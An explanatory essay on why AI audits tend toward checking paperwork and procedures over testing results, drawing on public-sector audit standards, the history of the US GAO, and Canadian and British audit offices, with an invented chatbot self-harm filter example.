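# Why AI audits drift toward checkbox compliance: evidence from public auditing

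## What auditors check: documents, procedures, controls and results

An auditor compares an organization's conduct, or the information it publishes, with a set of standards and reports a conclusion to people who rely on it. Accountants audit company accounts, national audit offices audit government programs, and a newer group of firms, academics and nonprofits audits artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as hiring software and chatbots. One AI auditor may read the developer's policies and interview its managers, while another runs the system on hundreds of inputs and counts the errors. Both can issue a favorable report, but only the second has direct evidence of how the system behaves.

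Government auditors met this difference long before AI developers did. From the 1970s on, many national audit offices began to ask whether public programs achieve their aims, as well as checking accounts and compliance with rules, but only some of them ended up testing results. Their professional standards also have precise terms for what an auditor has checked.

### The parts of an audit

The standards come from INTOSAI, the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions. A supreme audit institution is a country's national audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) describes an audit as a systematic search for evidence on whether information, or the actual state of things, meets established criteria. An audit involves at least three separate parties. The auditor examines the subject matter,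 the responsible party (or auditee) answers for it, and the intended users (a legislature, a regulator, the public) read the report and act on it.

Audit criteria are the standards against which the auditor judges the evidence. They can come from a statute, a technical standard or accepted good practice, and INTOSAI expects the auditor to consider whether they are relevant, complete and objective. The audit's scope is the systems, risks and period it covers. Auditors can gather evidence by reading records, questioning staff, watching work, recalculating figures, or repeating a procedure to see whether it gives the same result (reperformance). They need enough evidence, and it has to be relevant to the question. Training certificates, for example, are poor evidence about anything other than training, however many the auditor collects.

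The auditor's conclusion has an assurance level, which is the degree of confidence it is meant to provide. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor states that, in their opinion, the auditee complies. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states that they found nothing to suggest a breach. When the evidence is unfavorable or missing, the auditor can modify the opinion. A qualified opinion makes an exception for particular items, an adverse opinion reports failures that are both serious and widespread, and a disclaimer records that the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge. Disclaimers matter wherever auditees control access, because an auditor who is refused evidence can publish that as the result of the audit.

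Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the auditee measures itself against the criteria and the auditor checks the resulting statement. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor chooses the subject and the criteria and does the measuring. Financial audits are always attestation engagements, performance audits are normally direct reporting engagements, and compliance audits can be either.

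### Financial, compliance and performance audits

In a financial audit, the auditor checks whether an organization's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud serious enough to influence the people who use them. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the organization followed the rules and procedures that bind it, such as laws, budget resolutions, internal policies or agreed terms.

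A performance audit examines economy, efficiency and effectiveness. INTOSAI's guide *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2019) places these along a chain from inputs (money, staff, materials) to outputs (the goods and services a program delivers) to outcomes (the effects of those outputs). Economy means keeping down the cost of inputs of the right quality, efficiency means getting the most output from them, and effectiveness means meeting the objectives and achieving the intended results. For example, a city's vaccination program is economical if it buys good vaccines cheaply and efficient if its nurses give many injections per shift. Its effectiveness depends on how many people fall ill.

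In assessing effectiveness, the guide separates whether the objective was achieved from whether the program caused it. Illness may fall, for example, because the winter was mild and not because of the program. The most rigorous way to test causation is to compare people the program reached with people it did not, ideally in a randomized trial, but this is often impractical. INTOSAI therefore describes, without disapproval, an alternative that performance auditors often use, which is to examine conditions they believe are necessary for effectiveness, such as good management practices and procedures, instead of measuring effectiveness itself. The guide also recognizes a "system-oriented" approach, in which the auditor checks whether the auditee has a sound plan, a good monitoring system and regular reviews.

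An auditor can meet professional standards for a performance audit without testing any results. Academic definitions do not settle whether a performance audit must test them. *Performance auditing in the public sector* (Rana, Steccolini and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 125 papers from 1971 to 2020 and reported that audit offices around the world interpret "performance audit" differently. Of those papers, 109 were qualitative, most of them case studies, and only 11 used quantitative methods, so they provide limited evidence for general claims about what performance audits achieve.

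### Four questions about one chatbot

An audit's name does not show how much the auditor checked, so it helps to separate four questions an auditor can ask about any safeguard: whether the document exists, whether people followed the procedure, whether the control works, and whether the result is acceptable.

In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot that must pass any message suggesting self-harm to a human. The company has a written policy requiring this, all staff have completed the training, and a software filter meant to recognize such messages is active. A tester then sends 400 messages suggesting self-harm, and the filter misses 52.

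| Question | What the auditor looks at | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | The written policy | Pass |
| Did people follow the procedure? | Training records | Pass |
| Does the control work? | The filter's settings, then the 400 test messages | Active, but catches only 87% |
| Is the result acceptable? | The miss rate against a limit, here 5% | Fail: 13% missed |

Whether the control works depends on what "works" means. An auditor who sees the filter switched on in the settings, or who sends one obvious message and gets an alert, will record that the control works. Finding out how reliably it works takes all 400 messages, and it worked on 348 of them. The training record is no help with the other 52, because those messages never reach the trained staff.

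Judging whether 87% is acceptable requires a criterion, which can't come from the test itself. If the company had promised to miss no more than 5% of these messages, the filter would clearly fail. Assuming the test messages resemble real ones, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 10% to 17%, which is too high to blame on an unlucky sample. With 10,000 such messages a month, about 1,300 would go without a human reply. If neither the policy nor any regulation sets a limit, the auditor has to propose one and defend it, or the audit will end without anyone having judged whether the result is acceptable.

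The number of test messages also matters. If the true miss rate is 13%, an auditor who tries five messages has about an even chance of seeing no misses (0.87 to the fifth power is 0.50). With 20 messages, that chance falls to about 6%. An auditor who saw no misses in five messages could truthfully report that nothing had come to light, which is the wording of limited assurance. But INTOSAI requires even limited assurance to be meaningful to the reader, and five messages would hardly meet that requirement.

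Sending the messages is a simple form of outcome testing, which means gathering direct evidence of what a program or system does rather than how people manage it. None of the 400 messages is harmless, so a filter that forwarded everything would score perfectly and overwhelm the staff with alerts. A forwarded message is also only an output. The test doesn't measure outcomes, such as whether somebody replied in time or whether the reply helped.

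### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the gap between what an organization formally commits to and what actually happens. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organizations adopt policies and structures because outsiders expect them, then let daily work diverge from them. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which people faithfully carry out a policy that does not produce the intended result.

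Auditors need different evidence to find each gap. If the chatbot company's staff had skipped the training, or an engineer had switched the filter off, practice would have departed from policy, and a careful compliance auditor could find that out from logs and interviews. In the example, the staff took the training and the filter is running, but 13% of the messages are still missed. Checking procedures, however carefully, will not reveal this unless the criteria include a miss rate and somebody measures it. Bromley and Powell also suggested that gaps between means and ends become more common as outside pressure for accountability grows. If they are right, stricter compliance auditing may partly replace gaps between policy and practice with gaps between means and ends, which compliance auditors do not look for.

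### Power's "audit society" and its critics

The best-known explanation of why auditors settle on the auditee's paperwork comes from Michael Power of the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argued that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver in practice, and that organizations meanwhile formalize their work to make it auditable. His 1994 essay of the same title contains much of the mechanism, which Maltby (2007) retraces in order to attack it in *There is no such thing as audit society*. In Power's account, auditors shift from inspecting what an organization does to inspecting its system for monitoring itself, and the organization arranges its work so that they have something to inspect. A favorable report then comforts regulators and the public by its form, whether or not the audit could have detected a failure. This can be called ritualized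 assurance. Nobody can quite tell afterwards whether an audit succeeded, and the usual response to continued anxiety is to commission more audits.

Power later applied the argument to corporate risk management. A summary of his work, written for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes how the need to make risk systems auditable led to what practitioners call box-ticking, and how risks that were easy to audit drew more attention than complex ones. At the chatbot company, the training register is easier to audit than the filter's miss rate.

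Maltby complains that Power's argument can accommodate any evidence. Power declined to define an audit because he thought the idea mattered more than what auditors do in practice, so anything called an audit, from forensic to medical, counts as support for his thesis. Maltby also objects that Power left out the people who want audits to succeed: employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if auditors had warned them, and the charities and unions that campaign for environmental and social audits. Maltby cites a 1997 Ernst & Young audit, which reported lethal dangers to Nike's workers in Vietnam, to show that even audits that companies commission and pay for can produce unwelcome results. This one case is enough to refute the view that such audits are inherently empty, but it can't establish how often they produce unwelcome results.

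Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000) challenged Power's account empirically in *In Search of the Audit Society*, noting how little evidence anyone had gathered on the subject. They drew on official and unofficial reports and on interviews with auditors, inspectors and auditees in health care, police and schools. They found that audit was one part of a broader "performance measurement society", alongside inspection and self-assessment. This finding counts against Power's picture of auditing as the form of control that displaces the others, but much less against his claim about empty comfort. Bowerman and colleagues also described public-sector audit as an increasingly questionable function, and set out to dispel myths about its visibility and its contribution to public services.

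To find out how many failures the auditors missed, someone has to measure the auditee's results independently and compare them with the audit report, because documents and interviews cannot show this. Power's claim that audits reassure people without detecting failures is therefore best read as a hypothesis that may hold for some audit regimes and not others. Power (2021) allows for this in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. He still holds that the logic of the audit trail helps auditing perpetuate itself and expand, but adds that accounting and auditing do not inherently undermine value and may enhance it.

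### When a test of an AI system is an audit

The 400-message test by itself is an evaluation, which measures how a system behaves. It becomes audit evidence when an independent auditor compares it with criteria, within a stated scope, and reports a conclusion to someone who relies on it. If a developer tests its own chatbot and publishes the score, it has done an evaluation without an audit. An outside firm can also audit the company by reading its policy and training register, without learning how the chatbot responds.

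Researchers often use the word "audit" for work that lacks an independent auditor. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about "system integration" audits, which look beyond the AI model to how it works with other components, with its users and surroundings, or with other AI systems. The reviewers compared the 58 with three conditions drawn from aerospace certification: an independent outside auditor, a systematic process tied to a standard, and tests at the same level as the risk, so that a risk arising from the whole system is tested on the whole system.

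The documents met the condition on system-level testing largely because the reviewers had selected for it. Most had no external, independent auditor. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, and the system's developers took part in 46.6% of the audits. INTOSAI lists undue involvement of the auditee, such as being a member of the audit team, among the threats to auditor independence. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and the reviewers counted 33 different qualities assessed across the set. Almost two-thirds (65.5%) conceptualized or proposed a method instead of applying one. Davis and colleagues conclude that the audits in their sample "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

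The sample covers one strand of AI auditing and comes mostly from academic databases searched in November 2024. Commercial work is probably under-represented, so the figures describe what researchers publish as audits more than what companies buy. Audits required by law, such as New York City's bias audits of hiring software, may also look quite different.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Davis and colleagues point to a study that was meant to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only figures for the model, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches. The invented chatbot's 87% is also a sensitivity, and it measures only the filter. If the queue that carries alerts to the staff broke down every weekend, the filter would still score 87%, but no human would see any messages from Friday night to Monday morning.

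## How the US Government Accountability Office moved from vouchers to program results

For its first 25 years, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly checked whether federal payments were legal. After the Second World War, it stopped checking payments one by one and began to review how agencies controlled their own spending. In 1967 it started its first major evaluation of government programs, and by 1969 its auditors were reporting to Congress on whether job-training programs led to jobs.

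The fullest accounts come from inside the office. Trask (1991) wrote *GAO History 1921-1991* for GAO's own history program, and Havens (1990), who wrote *The Evolution of the General Accounting Office*, was one of GAO's most senior officials. Both accounts are more reliable on dates, laws and staff numbers than on how well the office did its job.

### Clerks and vouchers, 1921–1945

Congress created GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004, in the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921. The act also required the president to draw up an annual budget, and in Havens's view Congress wanted a counterweight, its own way of seeing how agencies spent the money. Until then, the government's auditors had worked in the Treasury, part of the executive branch they audited. The act moved them to an independent office under a Comptroller General, who could investigate any use of public money. Either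 house of Congress could also order an investigation, but for decades the houses rarely did.

John McCarl, a lawyer and the first Comptroller General, used these powers narrowly. He wrote in 1926 that the office's main function was to decide whether each payment or collection was lawful. Agencies sent their vouchers, the forms that recorded each payment, to Washington, where clerks compared them with the spending rules. When GAO asked the Interior Department how it intended to use a camera it had bought, Secretary Harold Ickes replied, "To take pictures, you damned fool." Apart from the top managers, GAO's only professional staff were lawyers.

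Under this method, GAO needed more clerks whenever the government spent more. Its staff grew from about 1,700 at its founding to about 5,000 by 1940 and more than 14,000 by 1945. It still had a backlog of 35 million vouchers in 1945, after receiving 61 million in 1944 alone.

Some of the checks that GAO did complete were worthless. To clear a backlog of transportation bills, it ran an accelerated audit from 1945 to 1947 and then dismissed many of its freight examiners. Some of them complained to Congress that many vouchers had been stamped "audited" although nobody had examined them. After public hearings in the House, GAO had to audit the freight bills again, and it found millions of dollars in overcharges. The first audit was ritualized assurance, because a stamped voucher looked the same whether or not anyone had read it.

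### Reviewing the agencies' own controls, 1945–1965

Lindsay Warren, a former congressman who ran GAO from 1940 to 1954, concluded that it could not go on checking everything. Two 1945 laws had already given the office a different kind of job, auditing more than 100 government-owned corporations, and Warren recruited certified public accountants to do it. They sampled transactions instead of examining them all, and followed up the questionable ones. They also asked how well each corporation's financial controls worked and whether its managers had made wise decisions.

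Warren then extended the approach to ordinary agencies. In 1947 he agreed with the Treasury and the president's budget bureau that agencies would check their own vouchers and keep their own accounts, while GAO set accounting principles and reviewed controls. Congress wrote this into law in the Budget and Accounting Procedures Act of 1950, which required the Comptroller General to follow generally accepted auditing principles and to consider how effective an agency's internal controls were. GAO issued its first manual for the new audits in 1952.

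Accountants replaced the clerks as the staff shrank. GAO's 2001 *History of the Government Accountability Office (GAO)* puts the staff at just under 7,000 in 1951, less than half the 1946 peak. By 1965 the staff had fallen to about 4,000, well over half of whom had college or university training in accounting.

Warren called the new work the "comprehensive audit". Auditors had to check whether an agency was doing what Congress had authorized, had proper authority for its spending, collected the revenue it was owed, and protected its assets and used them efficiently. They also checked whether the agency's reports gave Congress a sound basis for evaluating its operations, but they could do all of this without finding out whether a program had achieved anything.

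This step fits Michael Power's description of auditors who stop inspecting an activity and start inspecting the organization's system for monitoring itself. The defense work under Warren's successor, Joseph Campbell, fits it less well. Campbell's auditors examined individual defense contracts, publicly named contractors they believed the government had overpaid, and asked for refunds. The contractors were furious, and in 1965 Representative Chet Holifield held long hearings and accused GAO of treating the industry unfairly. Havens believes the hearings almost certainly hastened Campbell's retirement and probably made GAO much less aggressive in auditing defense contracts. Congress had defended GAO against several presidents who wanted to weaken it, but it could also punish GAO for unwelcome findings.

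### Evaluating programs, from 1967

Campbell's successor, Elmer Staats, was an economist who had spent almost 30 years at the budget bureau, where officials were starting to use structured analysis to choose between programs. Staats thought Congress could use the same kind of analysis to oversee those programs.

In 1967, the year after Staats took office, Congress amended the Economic Opportunity Act, the basis of President Johnson's anti-poverty programs. Senator Winston Prouty of Vermont sponsored a provision directing the Comptroller General to investigate how efficiently agencies ran the programs and how far the programs achieved their objectives. About 250 auditors, with the help of consultants, studied ten major programs, including Head Start and the Job Corps. They had to develop their own indicators of progress, because nobody had set criteria for judging the programs.

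In March 1969, GAO reported that employment programs, which received about half of the anti-poverty money, provided training, work experience and support, but that the apparent results in later employment and higher earnings were limited. An auditor who checked only that the training took place and that the grants went to permitted uses would have had no reason to criticize the programs. Congress generally received the report well, but Senator Walter Mondale, one of its critics, questioned whether GAO should take on work that required political judgment and expertise in fields such as health and education.

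Congress then made evaluation a permanent duty. Section 204 of the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 required the Comptroller General to "review and analyze the results of Government programs", including through cost-benefit studies, when Congress asked or on the Comptroller General's own initiative. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974 told GAO to develop methods for assessing program performance and to set up an evaluation office, and allowed it to hire outside experts. Requests from Congress grew quickly. By Havens's figures, they accounted for no more than 10% of GAO's reports in 1969. By fiscal year 1977, requests and audits required by law took up 35% of staff resources, and by 1988 the share was between 80% and 100%, depending on the subject.

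The staff changed more slowly. According to Trask, GAO began recruiting people with training in economics, engineering, mathematics and the social sciences in 1967, while the office's 2001 history dates the hiring of social scientists to the 1970s. The dates may differ because, by Havens's account, Staats first widened recruitment to business graduates and then added other disciplines. Almost all professional staff had accounting backgrounds in the early 1960s, but by 1977 only about 60% had joined as accountants or auditors. Staats also appointed four people from other fields to top positions between 1969 and 1974. In 1980 GAO reclassified most of its auditors and management analysts as "evaluators".

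GAO developed new auditing standards because the federal government was sending much more money to state and local governments in the 1960s, and the quality of local audits varied greatly. Several states had already added performance auditing to their financial audits, and in 1969 a group of state auditors asked Staats for help in compiling standards. GAO published the standards in 1972, and auditors soon called them the Yellow Book. The Yellow Book expanded the traditional audit to cover compliance with laws, economy and efficiency, and whether programs achieved their objectives. At first auditors could ignore it, but from 1984 Congress required them to follow it when auditing state and local governments that received federal financial assistance. INTOSAI's 1989 standards closely resembled it.

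By 2004 financial audits made up only about 15% of GAO's workload, according to Roll Call's *GAO Answers The Question* (2004). Most of the rest was program evaluation, policy analysis and legal work. The figure shows how far GAO had moved away from auditing accounts, but not how many of its evaluations measured results and how many examined management. GAO never gave up the older work, and its *Performance Auditing* (2013) calls financial and compliance audits essential alongside performance audits.

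### What happened to families who lost welfare benefits

An evaluation from the early 1980s shows what evidence this kind of work requires. In 1981 Congress tightened eligibility and cut benefits in Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a welfare program for poor families. It then asked GAO how the changes had affected the program's caseload and cost, how much the affected families worked, and how well off they were.

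A compliance auditor would have checked a sample of case files to see whether welfare offices had applied the new rules correctly, and every office could have passed regardless of what happened to the families.

GAO first examined national and state data, including databases that academic researchers maintained, and decided that it could not establish cause and effect from them. It then chose five sites with different economies and program rules, collected data from thousands of case records, and conducted hundreds of interviews with people who had lost benefits. Caseloads and costs had fallen and stayed down, and GAO found no indication that people had quit work to get their benefits back. But the affected families had lost significant income, and some suffered special hardship because they had also lost Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

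The interviews went furthest beyond a compliance audit, which checks an agency's records, because a welfare office has little reason to keep records on people it no longer pays. GAO chose the five sites for variety rather than at random, so families elsewhere may have lost more or less.

Evaluators also kept the accountant's habit of testing figures before using them. When Congress asked in the late 1980s whether air fares rose where one or two airlines dominated an airport, GAO first tested the Transportation Department's fare data and found outdated error filters that threw out valid fares. It corrected this problem before comparing 15 dominated airports with 38 others, and found that passengers paid more per mile at the dominated ones.

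### Tenure, money, access and publication

The Comptroller General serves a 15-year term, cannot be reappointed and retires on full salary, and so has little to gain by pleasing a president or a committee. Congress can remove the Comptroller General only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified causes, such as neglect of duty. Congress had not tried either when Havens wrote.

Congress funds GAO, so an agency that dislikes a report cannot withhold a fee or hire a different auditor. But Congress can cut GAO's budget, and it made the office shrink between 1993 and 1996. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 lists a net cost of about $940 million and the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff.

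Congress also has a large say in scope. GAO negotiates each requested study with the committee or member who wants it, and the agency under audit has no veto. Havens acknowledged the danger that a committee might want a report to back a position it already held. Before substantial work begins, GAO's leaders therefore review each proposed study to check whether it addresses the right question and whether its method could give a valid answer.

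The 1921 act gave GAO the right to examine any agency's records, but Congress did not let the Comptroller General go to court for them or subpoena contractors until 1980. Even then, the president or the White House budget director could block access to certain records by certifying that disclosure might substantially impair the government's operations. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that GAO had no right to see drug companies' records of indirect costs on certain government contracts.

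Before GAO publishes a report, a second staff member traces every number and factual statement back to the evidence. GAO usually sends the audited agency a draft and prints the agency's comments, with its own reply, in the final report. Unless the report is classified, GAO publishes it immediately or within a few weeks. The agency can therefore dispute a finding in public but cannot suppress it.

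These protections assume that a suitable person is chosen to head GAO. A 1980 law calls for a commission of congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates, although the president may choose someone else. Gene Dodaro's term expired at the end of 2025, and an acting head has run GAO since. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reported that Republican leaders skipped the commission in November 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, replied that the parties had simply submitted separate lists the last time, which they had, but only after the commission interviewed about 20 candidates.

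President Trump nominated Eric Ueland to lead GAO, which reviews the spending decisions of the White House budget office, where Ueland was a deputy director. Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had helped run (Heckman and Newhouse 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). By December 1 a Senate committee had advanced the nomination, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping it out of a group vote on the Senate floor (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). A partisan background does not determine how a Comptroller General will behave. McCarl had run the Republicans' congressional campaign committee before taking the job, and Trask credits him with establishing the office's independence, though his frequent conflicts were with a Democratic president's New Deal.

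### What the implementation rate measures

GAO's evaluators can recommend changes to an agency or to Congress but cannot order them, so GAO tracks its recommendations and publishes the status of those still open. It published one such list, *Director of National Intelligence*, in September 2026.

GAO reported for fiscal 2025 that agencies and Congress typically implement more than 70% of its recommendations. Since that year it has calculated the rate over five years, to give agencies time to act. The share of any year's recommendations that has been implemented tends to rise with time, so a five-year rate is not comparable with a rate over a shorter period. GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal 2025 and 1,173 in fiscal 2026, and it is too early to know what share of either year's recommendations agencies will eventually implement.

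The rate measures how often somebody acted on GAO's advice, not whether the action solved the problem. A corrected form counts as much as a redesigned program. If GAO advises an agency to write a plan for monitoring nursing homes, the agency has implemented the recommendation once it adopts the plan, even if care in the homes is no better. Auditors could also raise the rate by recommending only what agencies already meant to do.

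Serious warnings can also be ignored even when the average is high. For years, GAO and the housing department's inspector general warned about weak management and lax controls at the department, but congressional committees did not take up the matter until a scandal broke in 1989.

GAO also counts the money its work saves, which it put at $62.5 billion for fiscal 2026. The total includes $10.1 billion from Congress cutting Energy Department lending authority that the department did not expect to use. The savings figure does not measure whether the department's loans achieved their purpose.

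### Why GAO changed

The volume of wartime paperwork explains well why GAO moved from checking vouchers to reviewing controls. Even 14,000 people could not examine every voucher, as Warren said. But the paperwork is a poor explanation for GAO's later move to program results. By 1967 GAO had long since handed over most of the vouchers, and it could have kept reviewing controls indefinitely, much as many European and Canadian audit offices went no further than reviewing procedures.

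Demand from Congress is the best-documented explanation for the second step. The Prouty amendment came before GAO's first major evaluation, and the laws of 1970 and 1974 made evaluation a duty. Havens adds that Vietnam and Watergate left Congress distrustful of the executive branch and eager for another source of advice. But Congress had been able to order investigations since 1921 and had made little use of that power. Most of the growth in requests came after 1969, once GAO had shown what it could deliver, so the change itself probably created some of the demand.

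Staats already had the relevant ideas when he took office, before Congress gave him the mandate, and his 15-year term gave him time to hire and promote people who could carry them out. Campbell had the same broad powers under the 1921 act but modeled the office on an accounting firm. This contrast supports leadership as an explanation for the change. Havens gives Staats much of the credit, but he was hardly neutral, since Staats had brought him in from the budget bureau in 1974 to run the new program-analysis office.

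Professional ambition is harder to test because people seldom record it as their motive. The Holifield hearings had made contract audits politically dangerous, and Trask thinks this pushed GAO toward program studies. GAO's staff also grew again, from about 4,100 in the mid-1960s to about 5,300 in the late 1970s, as one would expect if the office had found new work. But several states had taken up performance auditing during the 1960s, and state auditors approached Staats in 1969. The idea was already spreading through the profession and did not depend on GAO or its head, which complicates both this explanation and the one based on leadership.

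The most plausible reading is that Staats made GAO capable of evaluating programs and that Congress made it hard for a later head to drop this work by writing it into law. But Staats's arrival, the first mandate and the wider recruitment all came within about two years, and we cannot tell from the history of a single office whether any one of them would have been enough.

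## Why European and Canadian audit offices often stopped at procedures

At least 164 national audit offices had a mandate for performance audits by 2012, according to *How do Supreme Audit Institutions deliver value?*, a review of research on what these offices achieve. A mandate lets auditors ask whether programs work but does not require them to measure results. Many offices have mostly examined how agencies manage their programs and track their own performance.

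Canada wrote performance audit into law in 1977, and Britain did so in 1983. Both laws mention effectiveness but limit what the auditor should do about it.

### What the two laws allow

The 1977 law survives as the Government of Canada's *Auditor General Act* (1985). It requires the Auditor General to report cases in which an agency spent money "without due regard to economy or efficiency". For effectiveness, it requires the Auditor General to report cases where "satisfactory procedures have not been established to measure and report the effectiveness of programs", and only if such procedures would have been appropriate and reasonable. The auditor therefore judges the economy and efficiency of the spending directly, but for effectiveness judges only the agency's procedures for measuring and reporting it.

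Suppose a department gives firms grants to create jobs. If it has no reliable way of counting the jobs, the auditor can report that. But if it counts them carefully and publishes that the grants created almost none, its procedures are satisfactory and the auditor has nothing to report under the clause.

The clause is one item in a list of examples, and the Auditor General is free to raise any other matter that seems significant. But the Office of the Auditor General of Canada has described its mandate in the clause's narrow terms. Its *Performance Audit Manual* (2004) explains that the 1977 law enabled the Auditor General to report whether anyone was measuring and reporting effectiveness. Parliament used almost the same wording in 2005, when it let the Auditor General inquire into organizations that receive federal funding.

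An auditor who works this way depends on the auditee to do the measuring. When the Office of the Auditor General of Canada followed up 21 of its audits from 1995 to 1999, it said it was reporting what management had told it. The auditors checked those claims for reasonableness but did not look exhaustively for evidence of their own. The department for Indigenous affairs, one of the slow cases, had made little progress in evaluating the impacts of settlements, so years after the original audit the auditors still had no good evaluation to rely on.

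Britain's *National Audit Act 1983* seems to give its auditor broader powers. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office (NAO), may examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources. Under the Act, however, this does not entitle the auditor "to question the merits of the policy objectives" of the department. The restriction was still in force in the Act's text as of July 2022.

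As written, the British law allows auditors to test outcomes. An auditor could count the jobs credited to the grants, estimate how many would have existed anyway, and report that the public got very little for its money, but could not argue that creating jobs in that region was the wrong aim. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because ministers who have staked their reputation on a grant scheme will take a finding that it doesn't work as an attack on their policy.

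The Canadian and British audit offices were independent of the bodies they audited, which did not choose, pay or direct them, so weak independence does not explain what followed. Canada's Auditor General serves a single ten-year term, has free access to information and can question people under oath. The National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016) explains that the head of the British office decides whether, when and how many examinations to carry out. The House of Commons votes the NAO's budget, a powerful committee of the House holds hearings on its reports, and the government has to respond.

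### How British auditors gathered their evidence

The most detailed record of how British auditors used these powers is Lonsdale's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Beyond Regularity* (2000). He reviewed more than 300 NAO performance audits, which the British call value-for-money reports, held focus groups with about 30 experienced auditors, and interviewed senior staff. The NAO sponsored the research, and Lonsdale had worked on these audits for much of the 1990s.

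For eight of the years between 1986 and 1998, Lonsdale counted the methods that each report mentioned. The counts for some of the main methods, grouped into three periods, are as follows.

| Method | 1986–88 (86 reports) | 1993–95 (137 reports) | 1997–98 (78 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the department's documents | 86 | 137 | 78 |
| Interviewing the auditee's staff | 86 | 137 | 78 |
| Visiting sites | 27 | 47 | 27 |
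| Surveys | 6 | 44 | 24 |
| Focus groups | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The auditors used documents and interviews in every report, and both come from the auditee. The share of reports using surveys rose from 7% in the first period to almost a third in the second. Some of this increase may come from better record-keeping, since reports from the 1980s gave few details of their methods.

The counts show which tools auditors used, but not what they were trying to find out. Auditors could use a survey to ask patients whether they got better, or to ask hospitals whether they had a complaints policy. Some of Lonsdale's examples did test what the public received. In 1993, auditors visited historic properties unannounced, as ordinary visitors, to see what was on offer, although they seem not to have tried this again for several years. A 1994 report on hospital catering compared patients' satisfaction with the cost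 of their meals and found that hospitals could satisfy patients without spending a lot.

An auditor needs two rarer methods to tell whether a program caused a result. One estimates deadweight, which is help beyond what was needed, such as a grant to a firm that would have made the same investment anyway. The other estimates displacement, which occurs when a subsidized firm takes on workers and a competitor lays off its own. Among the 301 reports, Lonsdale found one that estimated deadweight and one that estimated displacement. A 1991 report on job creation in Wales, outside the years he counted, attempted both. Two academics who studied the Welsh report thought its treatment of displacement was quite limited, but good enough to cast doubt on how officials had been evaluating such schemes.

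Justin Keen, a research fellow at the NAO from 1996 to 1998, reached a similar view from working alongside the audit teams. According to Lonsdale's summary of his account, the auditors dealt with processes more than outcomes and rarely tackled causation.

The reasons were partly practical. A typical study had a budget of £180,000 to £220,000 and four to six months for fieldwork, and the parliamentary committee expected a steady supply of reports. Auditors therefore tended not to follow people over time to see what became of them. Some focus group members wondered whether following people was really impossible or whether nobody had proposed it.

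The NAO had to "clear" each report with the department before publication, so both had to agree that the facts were right and the presentation fair. Keen thought the need for agreement dominated the design of the studies. Auditors and departments can agree much more easily on what a memo contains than on how many jobs would have existed without a grant. GAO's auditors can print the agency's objections, so they have less reason to avoid a finding the agency will dispute. British auditors also had little to gain in Parliament from more ambitious evidence, because most of those in the focus groups thought committee members took the methods for granted.

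### Five countries, different kinds of auditor

European auditors varied too much for the British to be typical. Pollitt, Girre and colleagues compared the national audit offices of Britain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Sweden in *Performance or Compliance?* (1999). The team, which included Lonsdale, read published audits and interviewed auditors. A colleague from the office they were visiting always took part, which helped with language and access but also means that the findings partly reflect how the staff saw their own offices.

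Pollitt and colleagues argue that audit offices face a series of strategic choices and had so far chosen different paths. They describe four roles that a performance auditor can play:

- A magistrate judges whether officials obeyed the law. The French Cour des Comptes, whose members trained in public law, finance and economics, came closest to this role.
- A public accountant compares what public bodies did with what they claim to have done. This was the NAO's main role, and most of its auditors had trained in accounting.
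- A researcher tries to produce new knowledge with defensible methods. Sweden's office, which mostly employed graduates in economics and the social sciences, leaned this way.
- A management consultant tries to help the auditee improve.

Auditors have to measure effects to do their job well only when they act as researchers. Sweden's office had no financial audit duties between 1967 and 1987, so its performance auditors developed their methods independently of accountants' habits. The Dutch office was staffed mostly by social scientists and public administration graduates. Each year it carried out five to ten major studies of program effectiveness, as well as reviews of management and of performance measurement. The Finnish office mostly examined efficiency.

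This fits the American experience, where GAO hired economists and social scientists at about the time it began to evaluate programs. But five countries are too few to separate the effect of who the auditors were from the effect of who wanted their reports. Barzelay (1997), in *Central audit institutions and performance auditing*, emphasized who wanted the reports. According to Lonsdale, Barzelay found that efficiency audits were the most common kind of performance audit in the wealthy countries of the OECD, because an office can do them with its existing staff and routines. Audits of program effectiveness appeared where the office served a powerful client that did not care about the line between policy and administration, as in the United States, Germany and Sweden. Britain did not fit the pattern well, since the NAO did some effectiveness audits in a system that the executive usually dominates.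 Barzelay's explanation was that the executive could influence these audits through conditions such as clearance.

### The effectiveness dilemma

In a 1999 article that Lonsdale discusses, Robert Schwartz asked why so few state auditors evaluate outcomes. People tend to distrust an agency's evaluation of its own program because the agency has a political stake in it, so an independent auditor is the obvious alternative. But an auditor who announces that a program has failed enters a political dispute, and the audit office's authority depends on staying out of such disputes. This is the effectiveness dilemma, and Schwartz thought the political danger was the main reason auditors avoided evaluating outcomes.

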